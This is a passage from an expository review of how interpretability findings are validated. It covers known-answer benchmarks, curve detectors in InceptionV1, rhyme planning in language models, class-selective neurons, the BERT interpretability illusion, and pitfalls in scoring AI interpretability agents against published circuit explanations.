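Researchers have other ways to get known answers, and each requires a different assumption.

| Source | What researchers know | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations | Every feature and when it is present | Real activations have the same form |
| Networks trained on chess or Othello | The position on the board | The network represents the board in the terms researchers use |
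| Networks built to contain a known algorithm | The algorithm and where it is | Ordinary training produces similar mechanisms |
| Sentences with labeled concepts | Which concepts each sentence contains | The network uses those concepts |

An advantage of board games is that the network learns in the normal way, so nobody has to decide in advance how it stores information. Researchers can check across thousands of positions whether a latent is active exactly when a knight is on a certain square. But a network might track "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces" instead of white and black. An SAE that correctly found those features would then score lower on a metric based on white and black. We also learn little from board games about the rare, word-like concepts that make up so much of language.

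InterpBench and similar projects plant a whole algorithm in a network, so they can test claims about how the network computes something as well as what it represents. As Furman pointed out, these networks are less realistic. Knowing the algorithm also leaves some questions open. In Miller and colleagues' compiled network, whether one connection belonged to the circuit depended on how they disabled it.

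Artificial activations, chess networks and networks with planted algorithms rest on very different assumptions, so they are unlikely to fail as tests in the same way. A metric that ranked SAEs correctly on all three would therefore have real convergent support. Good results on five artificial datasets from the same generator would mostly show that the metric is reliable.

### General standards for interpretability claims

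In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose five common standards for every method: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. They ask researchers to report all five, even when the results are unflattering, and to compare against baselines such as random directions.

Most of Barez and colleagues' measures are themselves proxies, and they acknowledge that other formulas might be just as good and that thresholds for success may be arbitrary. One measure is closer to a practical outcome because it tests whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behavior. Some people get an explanation of part of the model and others do not, everyone predicts what the model will do on new inputs, and the score is the difference in accuracy between the two groups. Barez and colleagues warn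 that such studies are expensive and that an explanation may be clear to an interpretability researcher but opaque to anyone else.

A position paper from May 2026 grades whole families of methods. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask whether the claims a method produces are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
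|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must base their decisions on concepts labeled by experts. "Attention" means explaining an output by the tokens that the model's attention heads weighted most. No family of methods meets all three standards.

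Some evidence supports the low mark for SAEs. Chanin cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when someone retrains the same SAE with a different seed. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that appeared in an SAE trained on chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text. The paper uses "reproducible" for both, but they are different problems. Reliability means finding the same features on a rerun, while an interpretation is valid only if the feature's meaning holds up on new kinds of text.

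The researchers assigned the grades by their own judgment, and they give no procedure that would let someone else arrive at the same ones. A single grade also probably cannot cover a whole family of methods. It is easy to test whether a latent is active on Arabic script, but testing whether a model uses that latent to choose its next word takes a different and harder experiment.

Their standard of prediction is the most useful of the three, and they illustrate it with a model that translates from English to Spanish. The model has to choose a gender for "doctor" and chooses the masculine. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that controls the choice. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might detect men. Both interpretations fit every sentence in the data, so any score computed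 on that data will be the same for both. But they predict different results for a sentence about a doctor who is a woman, so testing even one such sentence can start to distinguish them.

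## What makes a qualitative finding trustworthy

Researchers who read latents or weights by hand have no score to validate, and error bars are of little use to them, so they need another way to tell a discovery from a coincidence. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure": a pattern in the observation that is too detailed to be noise and could only have come from the object under study, not from the instrument. The researcher doesn't have to understand the pattern for it to count.

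### Compared with a significance test

In a significance test, a researcher picks a hypothesis, preferably in advance, and calculates how often chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the real one. If that would happen very rarely, the researcher rejects chance as the explanation. With the signal of structure, the researcher finds a pattern nobody predicted and rejects noise and artifacts as explanations because neither could plausibly produce something so intricate.

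Both methods rule out one explanation without establishing another. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) recounts a good example from the history of cell theory, though for a different purpose. In 1839 the biologist Theodor Schwann correctly claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, but he was badly wrong in claiming that cells form much as crystals do. Anyone with a microscope could see that cells were real, but seeing them did not show where they came from.

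Olah and Jermyn also argue that an overwhelming pattern survives cherry-picking. Robert Hooke published the first picture of cells in the 1660s, and it would have shown something real even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them. If chance produces a pattern with probability $p$, and a researcher looks at $N$ objects and reports only the best one, the probability of a false discovery is

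$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If chance produces a pattern in any one object with probability $p = 0.01$, the probability that at least one of 300 independent objects shows it by chance is 95%. With $p = 10^{-12}$, that probability is about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. Selecting the best of 300 objects multiplies the probability of a chance finding by at most 300, which greatly weakens ordinary evidence but hardly matters for a pattern that chance would almost never produce.

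Nobody needed to calculate $p$ for Hooke's cells, but for less spectacular patterns, a rough calculation can show how much depends on what counts as chance. One of Olah and Jermyn's examples comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons called curve detectors, each of which responds to curved edges with a particular orientation. A later curve detector gets part of its input from an earlier, simpler one through a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each position in a small patch. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights in this grid lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them.

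Suppose, as a null model, that a coin toss decides whether each of the 25 weights is positive. The chance of one particular arrangement is 1 in 33.5 million. Other arrangements would have impressed the researchers too, and if there are 1,000 impressive ones, the chance of seeing any of them is about 1 in 34,000. But neighboring weights might tend to be alike for some uninteresting reason. If the grid amounts to only eight independent coin tosses, it has 256 possible arrangements, and if 20 of those would impress researchers, a meaningless grid will impress them about 8% of the time.

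One attractive grid is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The better evidence is that curve detectors with different orientations have correspondingly rotated curves of weights, so a researcher who has seen one grid can predict the rest. InceptionV1 has ten of these detectors in the layer the team studied most. Even if each of the other nine had a 1 in 256 chance of matching its prediction by luck, all nine would match only about once in $5 \times 10^{21}$ tries.

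### Where the structure comes from

The weights are also the same for every input image, so a curve found in them can't have come from any particular image.

DeepDream images, another of Olah and Jermyn's examples, are less clear-cut. DeepDream repeatedly alters an image to strengthen the activity of part of a network, which fills the image with detail. Olah and Jermyn argue that this detail can only come from the network. That is true of an animal face that appears in a photograph of clouds, but not of the clouds themselves, which were in the original photograph.

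Olah and Jermyn's counterexample is the saliency map. Tests with random networks showed that its structure can come mostly from the input image. The map may still contain information about the network, but its appearance can't establish this, so a researcher needs another argument or experiment. Olah and Jermyn generalize that when an observation involves several interacting things, such as a network and an input, researchers should consider each as a possible source of what they see before attributing it to the network.

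This rule applies to the most common kind of inspection in SAE research, which is reading a list of passages that activate a latent. The list depends on the network, the SAE and the text. If all twenty passages are about sports shoes, the pattern is far too orderly to be noise, but it may come from the text. Heap and colleagues found latents with similarly tidy lists even in networks with random weights.

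Olah and Jermyn count the signal of structure as one sign of good qualitative work. Another is a principled understanding of what one is looking at and why it makes sense to look there. A magnifying glass makes things bigger, and a network computes with its weights, so a pattern seen through the glass or in the weights has a fairly direct meaning. By this standard, a pattern in an SAE's latents is less trustworthy, because the SAE is itself a trained network whose objective is only a proxy for finding features.

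The signal of structure can appear in summary statistics as well as in pictures. Olah and Jermyn give the example of scaling laws. When researchers plot networks' loss against their size on logarithmic axes, the points fall along a smooth straight line, and a pattern that regular needs an explanation.

They also think interpretability has many obvious patterns left to find, whereas in mature fields people have already found most of them. If so, the method should become less useful as the field ages, because the remaining patterns will be fainter and easier to confuse with noise.

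### Ten neurons that detect curves

The curve detectors are probably the most thoroughly inspected neurons in any artificial network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the ten neurons they studied in *Curve Detectors* (2020), but they spent months. They chose curves because most researchers already accepted that networks detect edges, while many doubted that neurons detect anything as complex as an ear or a face. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and they are easy to draw.

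It is easy to show that an image usually contains a curve when one of these neurons fires strongly. The team wanted to defend four stronger claims:

- **Causality:** the neuron responds to the curve, and not to something that tends to accompany curves.
- **Generality:** it responds to curves of many sizes, colors and textures.
- **Purity:** it has no other significant function.
- **Family:** the ten neurons detect the same thing at different angles and together cover all of them.

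Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence, each of which makes a different alternative less likely:

| Evidence | What the researchers did | Alternative it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Adjusted an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and got a curve | The neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves |
| Dataset examples | Looked at real photographs that activate the neuron to different degrees | It behaves differently on ordinary images, or often responds to something else |
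| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds | It depends on other things in the photographs |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs until one neuron stopped firing and the next one started | The ten neurons detect unrelated things |
| Implementation | Read the weights leading into the neuron | A second strong cause of firing has gone unnoticed |
| Use | Checked which later neurons rely on it | The network ignores its output |
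| Handwritten circuit | Set weights by hand to detect curves in the same way | The explanation is too vague to work |

No single kind of evidence would be enough. Feature visualization shows what excites a neuron most, but the neuron might respond to something else at lower levels of activity. Photographs show what happens at those levels, but the photographs that most excite one of the neurons include many clocks, so someone who saw only these might call it a clock detector. Yet the neuron also responds to some drawings of a bare curve, with no clock in them, at up to 24 standard deviations above its average.

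The neurons tolerate a wide range of curvatures and respond weakly even to straight edges, so they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. The researchers also tested this with drawings of angles. A neuron responded if either side of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the angle as a whole came closest to that curve. The response grew as they rounded off the corner step by step, as it should in a curve detector.

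For the last row of the table, members of the team built their own version of the curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the handmade neurons and InceptionV1's respond similarly to curves across a range of radii and orientations. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, so the explanation must have been fairly specific for someone to set them by hand. The handmade version handled varied colors and textures less well than the original, so the explanation left out some of what the network does.

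### Counting what the neuron responds to

The researchers also used numbers. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each image had activated one of the neurons. The categories separated cleanly by activation, and the images that activated the neuron strongly almost always showed a curve.

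But strong activity is very rare. The neuron is active on only about 11% of image patches, usually weakly, and many of the patches that activate it weakly were labeled as having no curve. By a simple count, then, the neuron rarely detects curves.

Cammarata and colleagues argued that weak activity matters less because it influences the rest of the network less, so they weighted each case by how strongly the neuron fired. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on 9% of images and at strength 200 on 1%. The strong cases are a tenth of the images on which it fires, but they contribute 2.0 of its average output of 2.9, or 69%. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the real neuron's output.

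That figure is lower than the pictures might suggest. The team attributed the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. There clearly were labeling errors, because Cammarata saw afterimages after staring at hundreds of curves and could no longer tell whether faint ones were real. The team checked doubtful images by drawing pictures of what had excited or inhibited the neuron in each one. Many showed a subtle curve, and the team concluded that in these cases the neuron was better at spotting curves than a person.

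This may well be right, but the check isn't independent. The pictures combine the activity that an image causes in the previous layer with the curve neuron's weights. Those weights are arranged in a curve, so the pictures could make a faint curve look clearer than it is. This risk is the reverse of the one with saliency maps, where people credit the network with structure that came from the image.

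Cammarata and colleagues also reported results that complicated their account. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could change a neuron's activity by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile. A neuron in the next layer looked like another curve detector with some odd extra responses, but photographs showed that it detected the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The team described this as a judgment call and an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

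The ten neurons also left gaps in the range of angles they covered, which the researchers attributed partly to neurons that respond to curves at two different angles. Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the same network and found more curve detectors that filled gaps. This is good evidence that the detectors form a family, because the earlier work had implied where the missing detectors should be, and they were later found there with a different method.

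Olah and colleagues did not rule out that something other than curves occasionally activates the curve detectors. They concluded only that any such cause must be rare or weak. They had also seen curve detectors in several other image networks, but called this evidence anecdotal.

### A model that chooses its rhyme in advance

Researchers can't draw a synthetic "plan" for a language model as they can draw a curve, so they have to rely more on interventions. In the best-known case, from 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line described someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit".

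A model could produce this rhyme in two ways, which *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) calls improvisation and planning. An improvising model looks for a rhyme only when it gets to the last word of the line. A planning model chooses a candidate rhyme before it starts the line and writes towards it. Both can produce the same couplet, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the poem.

The Anthropic team used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents learn to reproduce what a network's layers compute. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. This alone was weak evidence of a plan, because the latents might have reflected words that sound like "grab it" without affecting what came next.

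The team therefore intervened at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line that led up sensibly to "green", though it no longer rhymed. If the latents had recorded only the sound of the first line, these interventions should not have changed the second.

The team estimated that its method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the examples it highlighted were successes. This selection barely weakens the claim that the model sometimes plans a rhyme, but it would matter a great deal for a claim about how often models plan.

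According to a project description on Manifund, a site for funding research, Anthropic had provided only a single piece of evidence for a single prompt. That criticism seems harsh, since suppressing one word and adding another are different tests with different predicted results. But it was sensible for the project to seek detailed quantitative evidence, and several groups pursued the same aim in 2026.

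In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) set out to measure planning in question answering as well as rhyme, using much simpler techniques than a transcoder. They started from the qualitative study of Claude, so their metrics grew out of a qualitative finding, as Olah and Jermyn expected metrics to do.

Other groups found that "planning" covers several behaviors. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied the Qwen-3 family of open models and distinguished forward from backward planning. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a future word leads it to write that word. It plans backward if it also chooses the words in between to suit that future word. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, steering the rhyme latents changed the rhyme, which is evidence of forward planning.

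To test for backward planning, they took lines that models had written under steering, removed the last word of each, and asked the models to finish them without steering. If a model had prepared the line for the new rhyme, it should tend to choose that rhyme again. Instead, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so they had aimed at a new ending under steering without doing much to prepare for it.

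*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200 to see where in the text a model's activations reveal the coming rhyme. Probes worked better at the end of the first line and at the line break than at later positions. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model showed a clear advantage at the line break. The paper calls these representations "planning-compatible", which is suitably cautious because the last word of the first line already determines the rhyme. A probe could succeed by detecting the sound the next line has to match, even if the model hasn't chosen a word.

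*Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) reports the most skeptical result. The researchers applied Anthropic's kind of intervention to open models with publicly available transcoders. Changing the latents at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any model or for any pair of rhymes. They also tried steering throughout the line. The added word appeared in 1,545 lines, but in 1,540 of these it was the first word. The rhyme never changed to the intended one, and the intervention affected only the next token.

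This is a reason not to assume that language models in general plan rhymes at the line break. It isn't strong evidence that these models don't plan, because the search started from latents that make a model write a rhyme word and, as the paper acknowledges, would have missed a plan in some other form. It also doesn't contradict the result for Claude, which is a different model.

Anthropic made a much broader claim in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which borrows an idea from theories of the human mind. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), explains that people are unaware of most of what their brains do, but can describe some of it, control it and use it to reason deliberately.

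A comparison with so many parts needs more than one kind of evidence, because a model might be able to name something it represents without using it in reasoning, or use something it can't name. The four claims about curve detectors are a useful precedent because the team stated each one separately and said which experiments supported it.

### When qualitative analysis is the better method

People need to look at individual cases when they don't yet know the right categories. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. These neurons seem to help the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Nobody had predicted such a feature, so a benchmark built from concepts chosen in advance would have had no label for it.

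Qualitative findings are also more trustworthy when the effect is large. If suppressing a latent changes the last word of a poem every time, and the word never changes otherwise, a few examples are convincing. But nobody will notice by reading that an intervention has raised the frequency of some word from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, a researcher would need roughly 1,600 poems with the intervention and 1,600 without it.

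A qualitative finding is also easier to trust when it claims only that something exists. One well-tested case is enough to show that a language model can choose a rhyme in advance, no matter how many prompts the researchers discarded before finding it. Studying a handful of cases cannot show that a model never does this.

Metrics also need this kind of checking, as Anthropic's team found with its tanh penalty. A sensible check is to mix latents that score high on a metric with latents that score low, then read them without knowing which are which. If the reader can't tell the two groups apart, the metric probably doesn't track anything the reader would call understandability.

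Even a careful check of this kind has limited power if the sample is small. A reader who inspects 30 random latents and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of latents are faulty. In an SAE with a million latents, almost 100,000 could still be faulty. Close reading is also a poor way to decide which of two similar SAEs is better, or how much of a network's behavior a mechanism accounts for.

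Qualitative analysis is worst at showing how common something is, especially when the method works only on some cases. Suppose researchers can interpret a quarter of the prompts they try and find planning in 80% of those. The overall share could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the remaining prompts involve planning, to 95%, if all of them do. Trying more prompts won't narrow this range unless the method starts to work on the kinds of prompt where it now fails.

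## How qualitative analysis misleads

Olah and Jermyn complain that interpretability researchers trust numbers too readily. Leavitt and Morcos had earlier made nearly the opposite complaint. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and striking examples, and that this had led to "illusory progress" and misleading conclusions.

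Researchers arguably too often assume, without checking, that a method reflects something meaningful about the network and that the examples in a paper are typical. A good picture makes both assumptions easy to accept because it gives people a strong feeling of understanding, whether or not it is accurate. People who inspect examples by eye can also unintentionally pick the most attractive ones or see what they expected to see.

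Intuition can mislead in high-dimensional spaces. In 768 dimensions, the size of one layer of the language model BERT, a typical point drawn from a standard normal distribution is about $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ units from the center. Nearly all the points lie between 25 and 30 units away, in a thin shell with almost nothing inside it. Most people would expect the points to crowd around the center, because a bell curve is highest in the middle.

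Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition, but as a source of hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. One of their two cautionary examples is saliency maps. Besides the tests with random networks, they cite two studies in which the maps gave people little or no help in predicting what a network would do. The other example is a kind of neuron that many researchers had assumed to be important.

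### Neurons that respond to one class

An image classifier sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" and "truck". Many of its neurons respond much more strongly to one class than to the others, even in early and middle layers. In the 2010s researchers often presented such neurons as evidence of how a network works. The neurons were easy to name, and neuroscientists had won several Nobel Prizes for studying what single neurons respond to. One influential study found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict text. It seemed natural to assume that a neuron responding mainly to cats was important for recognizing them.

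Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption. They scored each neuron's selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity on its favorite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity on all the others. If these are 6 and 2, the selectivity is 4/8, or 0.5. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all of them scores 0.

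Neurons that carry information about several classes score low on the index. Suppose there are five classes of animal and five of vehicle, and a neuron has an activity of 3 on every animal and 0 on every vehicle. It separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but its selectivity is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and got similar results with a measure that doesn't have it.

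They then disabled neurons one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so disabling the more selective neurons tended to do less damage.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected that overall performance hides the effect of removing a single neuron. Removing one tended to significantly reduce accuracy on a few classes, and a neuron's selectivity predicted its importance to particular classes reasonably well. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and its accuracy on one of them falls by 50 percentage points, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points.

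Disabling neurons in a finished network also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the network's average selectivity. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained each version of a network called ResNet18 on small photographs 20 times, with these results:

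| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with ordinary training |

Accuracy suffered only when selectivity fell to around 0.10 or below. A different network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about 2% in accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity made ResNet18 less accurate at every strength the researchers tried, and at $\alpha = 5$ its accuracy was about 25%.

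A network could have kept its selectivity despite the penalty by spreading it over combinations of neurons, so the researchers searched for the most selective combinations they could find. The penalty had made these less selective too, except in the last two layers they examined, which were close to the output.

These experiments refuted the hypothesis that an image classifier needs class-selective neurons to be accurate, but they provide much less evidence about features in general. A curve detector responds to curves in pictures of many classes, so it may have low class selectivity and still be important. Most researchers now also look for features in directions rather than single neurons, roughly as Leavitt and Morcos recommended.

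Later work qualified the result. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that selectivity rises sharply during the first pass through the training data, then falls again in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty on selectivity in those layers reduced accuracy if applied from the start, but had little effect if it began after the first pass. The selective neurons in a finished network therefore seem to be partly left over from an earlier stage of training when they were useful, which nobody could have learned by looking only at finished networks.

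In this case a quantitative test corrected an intuition, although that intuition already involved a metric. Researchers could calculate a neuron's selectivity precisely, but they had not checked whether selective neurons mattered to the network. Olah and Jermyn complain about this same gap between a metric and a property.

### One neuron with three meanings

Reading examples can also mislead people about what a neuron responds to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) followed a common procedure. They gave BERT a large set of sentences, chose a neuron in its last layer and read the sentences that activated it most.

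The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had used only one of these datasets would have been confident of an explanation that failed on the other two.

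Each of these patterns is too orderly to be noise, but much of the structure came from the text, so each meets only half of Olah and Jermyn's standard for a signal of structure.

To find out how common the problem was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activations, and some random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

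| Source of the ten sentences | Both readers saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons. At least one reader also saw a pattern in just over half of the random sets of ten sentences, so one person's impression of a pattern is weak evidence. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

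Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three reasons. First, BERT gives similar vectors to sentences on similar subjects, so these sentences form clusters. Some cluster lies farthest along any direction a researcher chooses, and it supplies many of the top ten sentences. Second, each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so a different cluster lies farthest along the same direction in each dataset. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One reader reported an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

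The researchers did find directions with a more consistent meaning. They divided each dataset's sentences into five groups, from least to most activating, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, though this is still far more than expected by chance. The words in these pairs were mostly ones like "can", "is" and "are", which give little indication of a sentence's topic.

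BERT is an old model, and this study used one vector for a whole sentence, so the figures may not carry over to SAE latents, which researchers usually study token by token. Using a mixed collection of text is a partial safeguard. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this and counted how many of the collection's source datasets each neuron's top examples came from. The count was always at least two, but that is a low bar, and the paper concedes that the illusion could still occur.

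### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

Even with mixed text, researchers can be misled if they read only the strongest examples. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described SAEs trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The most famous latent is called the Golden Gate Bridge feature. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it is active when the model reads about the bridge or sees a picture of it, and turning it up made Claude's replies focus on the bridge.

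Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, accepted that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the latent when it is very active. But Aizi estimated roughly, by looking at a graph, that this covers less than 10% of the cases in which the latent is active at all. Aizi compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". In the median case, Anthropic's automated system rated the text irrelevant to the bridge.

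A commenter replied that strong activations matter more and that each case should be weighted by the strength of its activation. The team that studied curve detectors had made a similar argument. On this view, a weak activation doesn't have to fit the latent's name. If a latent responds to a mixture of the bridge and positive sentiment, someone may understand it well when the bridge is present and poorly when it isn't.

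Whether the name is good enough depends on how people use the latent. Anthropic made Claude talk about the bridge by setting the latent to a very high value, where the name fits. Aizi contrasts this with using a latent for code errors to shut down an AI system when the latent is active too often. If only a tenth of its activations involve real errors, nine alarms in ten will be false. Raising the threshold would remove many of these false alarms, but the system would then miss errors that activate the latent only weakly.

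Aizi also drew a shakier conclusion from published examples. Anthropic had listed safety-related latents from SAEs of different sizes, and Aizi could match only 7 of the 22 from the smaller SAE with one from the largest. Aizi took this as evidence that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features. Another commenter pointed out that the list was probably not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that searching the largest SAE would turn up at least some of the missing latents.

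### Making inspection harder to fool

Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by reading examples from the whole range of activation strengths, but they have to keep track of how common each strength is. Suppose a latent's activations run from 0 to 10 and 90% of them are below 1. If a researcher divides the range into ten equal intervals and reads ten examples from each, 90 of the 100 examples will come from the strongest 10% of activations. Aizi suggested printing each interval's share of the activations next to its examples.

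Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on several datasets. Choosing new text for which rival explanations predict different activations also helps. Someone who thought neuron 221 detected songs could have tried it on Wikipedia sentences that are about songs but don't begin with a date, along with sentences that begin with a date but are about other things.

The people who judge the examples shouldn't know which source each one came from. *Towards Monosemanticity* hid the source when comparing SAE latents with neurons. Mixing in random examples, as in the BERT study, also shows how often the judges see patterns where there are none.

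Researchers can write down what they expect before they look. Leavitt and Morcos show how to sharpen a claim that is too vague for any result to contradict, such as that selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function. A better version predicts that disabling neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that disabling the most selective neurons will cause the largest drop. It also includes a rival prediction that if networks rely more on directions spread across neurons, removing those directions should do more damage.

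Leavitt and Morcos add that proving something exists rarely shows whether it matters. The class-selective neurons were real and easy to find, but that didn't show whether they mattered. Existence can still be interesting in itself if people had good reason to doubt it, as with a language model that chooses its rhymes in advance.

### Published explanations as an answer key

AI systems can now do some of this inspection, and someone has to judge whether their explanations are right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an AI agent's explanations of six circuits with those that human researchers had published. The agent was given the parts of each circuit and had to explain what each one did, whereas circuit scores such as faithfulness measure whether a set of parts can carry out a behavior.

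The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. It could see which tokens an attention head attended to and which words a part made more likely, and it could replace a part's output with that part's output on another sentence. After each round of experiments, it proposed several hypotheses and designed new tests. It averaged about 14 tool calls per part. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations with one of the human descriptions for that circuit.

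By this standard, the agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, though it rarely matched them perfectly. A simpler system, in which Claude answered once from a fixed set of results, did about as well. The score depended only on the final explanations, so the agent got no credit for testing its hypotheses on new sentences.

Haklay and colleagues then examined the disagreements and found that some of the human descriptions were doubtful. Earlier researchers had called one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Across 150 varied texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label has some basis, since a head that attended to tokens at random in a long passage would do this far less often. The earlier researchers had also studied the head on one narrow task, where it may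 be more consistent. But an agent that declined to call it a previous-token head would lose a point for a defensible answer.

Another study had labeled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the right object when a model must recall which object is in which box. Haklay and colleagues checked this on 500 examples and found that 28 of the 40 heads attended most to the right object in fewer than half of them. One of the 40 did so in 90% of the examples, and another in only 2%.

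The published descriptions came from qualitative judgment and may have served their original purpose well. When researchers use them as an answer key, agreement with them becomes a proxy for correctness and needs validation like any other metric. Suppose 20 of the key's 100 labels are wrong. An agent that explains every part correctly will score 80%, while one that repeats the published labels will score 100%.

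An easy answer key can also inflate the score. One of the six circuits completes phrases such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits greater than 32. The key gives one description for all eight of its attention heads and another for all four of its layers of neurons. An agent that knows whether a part is an attention head or a layer of neurons already has most of what it needs to give the right answer.

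### Memory or experiment?

Claude had also memorized at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, it listed attention heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognizing the task and usually didn't use the published terms. Its explanations also didn't fully match the published ones, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect memorization.

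Claude did not recognize the task with objects in boxes, but its guess about how a model might solve it resembled the published account. Newer models have probably seen more of the literature, which makes old circuits an even less reliable test.

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments at all, the researchers corrupted the results before showing them to it. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

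$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Suppose a head really gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8, and shuffling moves this value to "carpet", which had a probability near zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, both words get about 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.9$, "Mary" gets 0.08 and "carpet" gets 0.72.

Accuracy barely changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, both for the agent and for the simpler system, so Claude wasn't just reciting the paper. The small effect of moderate noise is harder to interpret. Claude may have relied on memory, or it may have identified the right name despite the noise, since that name would keep appearing across sentences while the wrong words changed each time.

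The test also can't show how well Claude would have done without remembering the published paper. Clean results point to the same answer as the paper, so memory could have helped Claude interpret them. A circuit that nobody has published would be a better test, but there would be no known answer to check Claude's against.

### A score based on swapping parts

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a score that needs no human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swapped the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to, and separately those that determine what it passes on. They measured how much each swap changed the model's predictions on 40 examples and used the average as the distance between the two heads.

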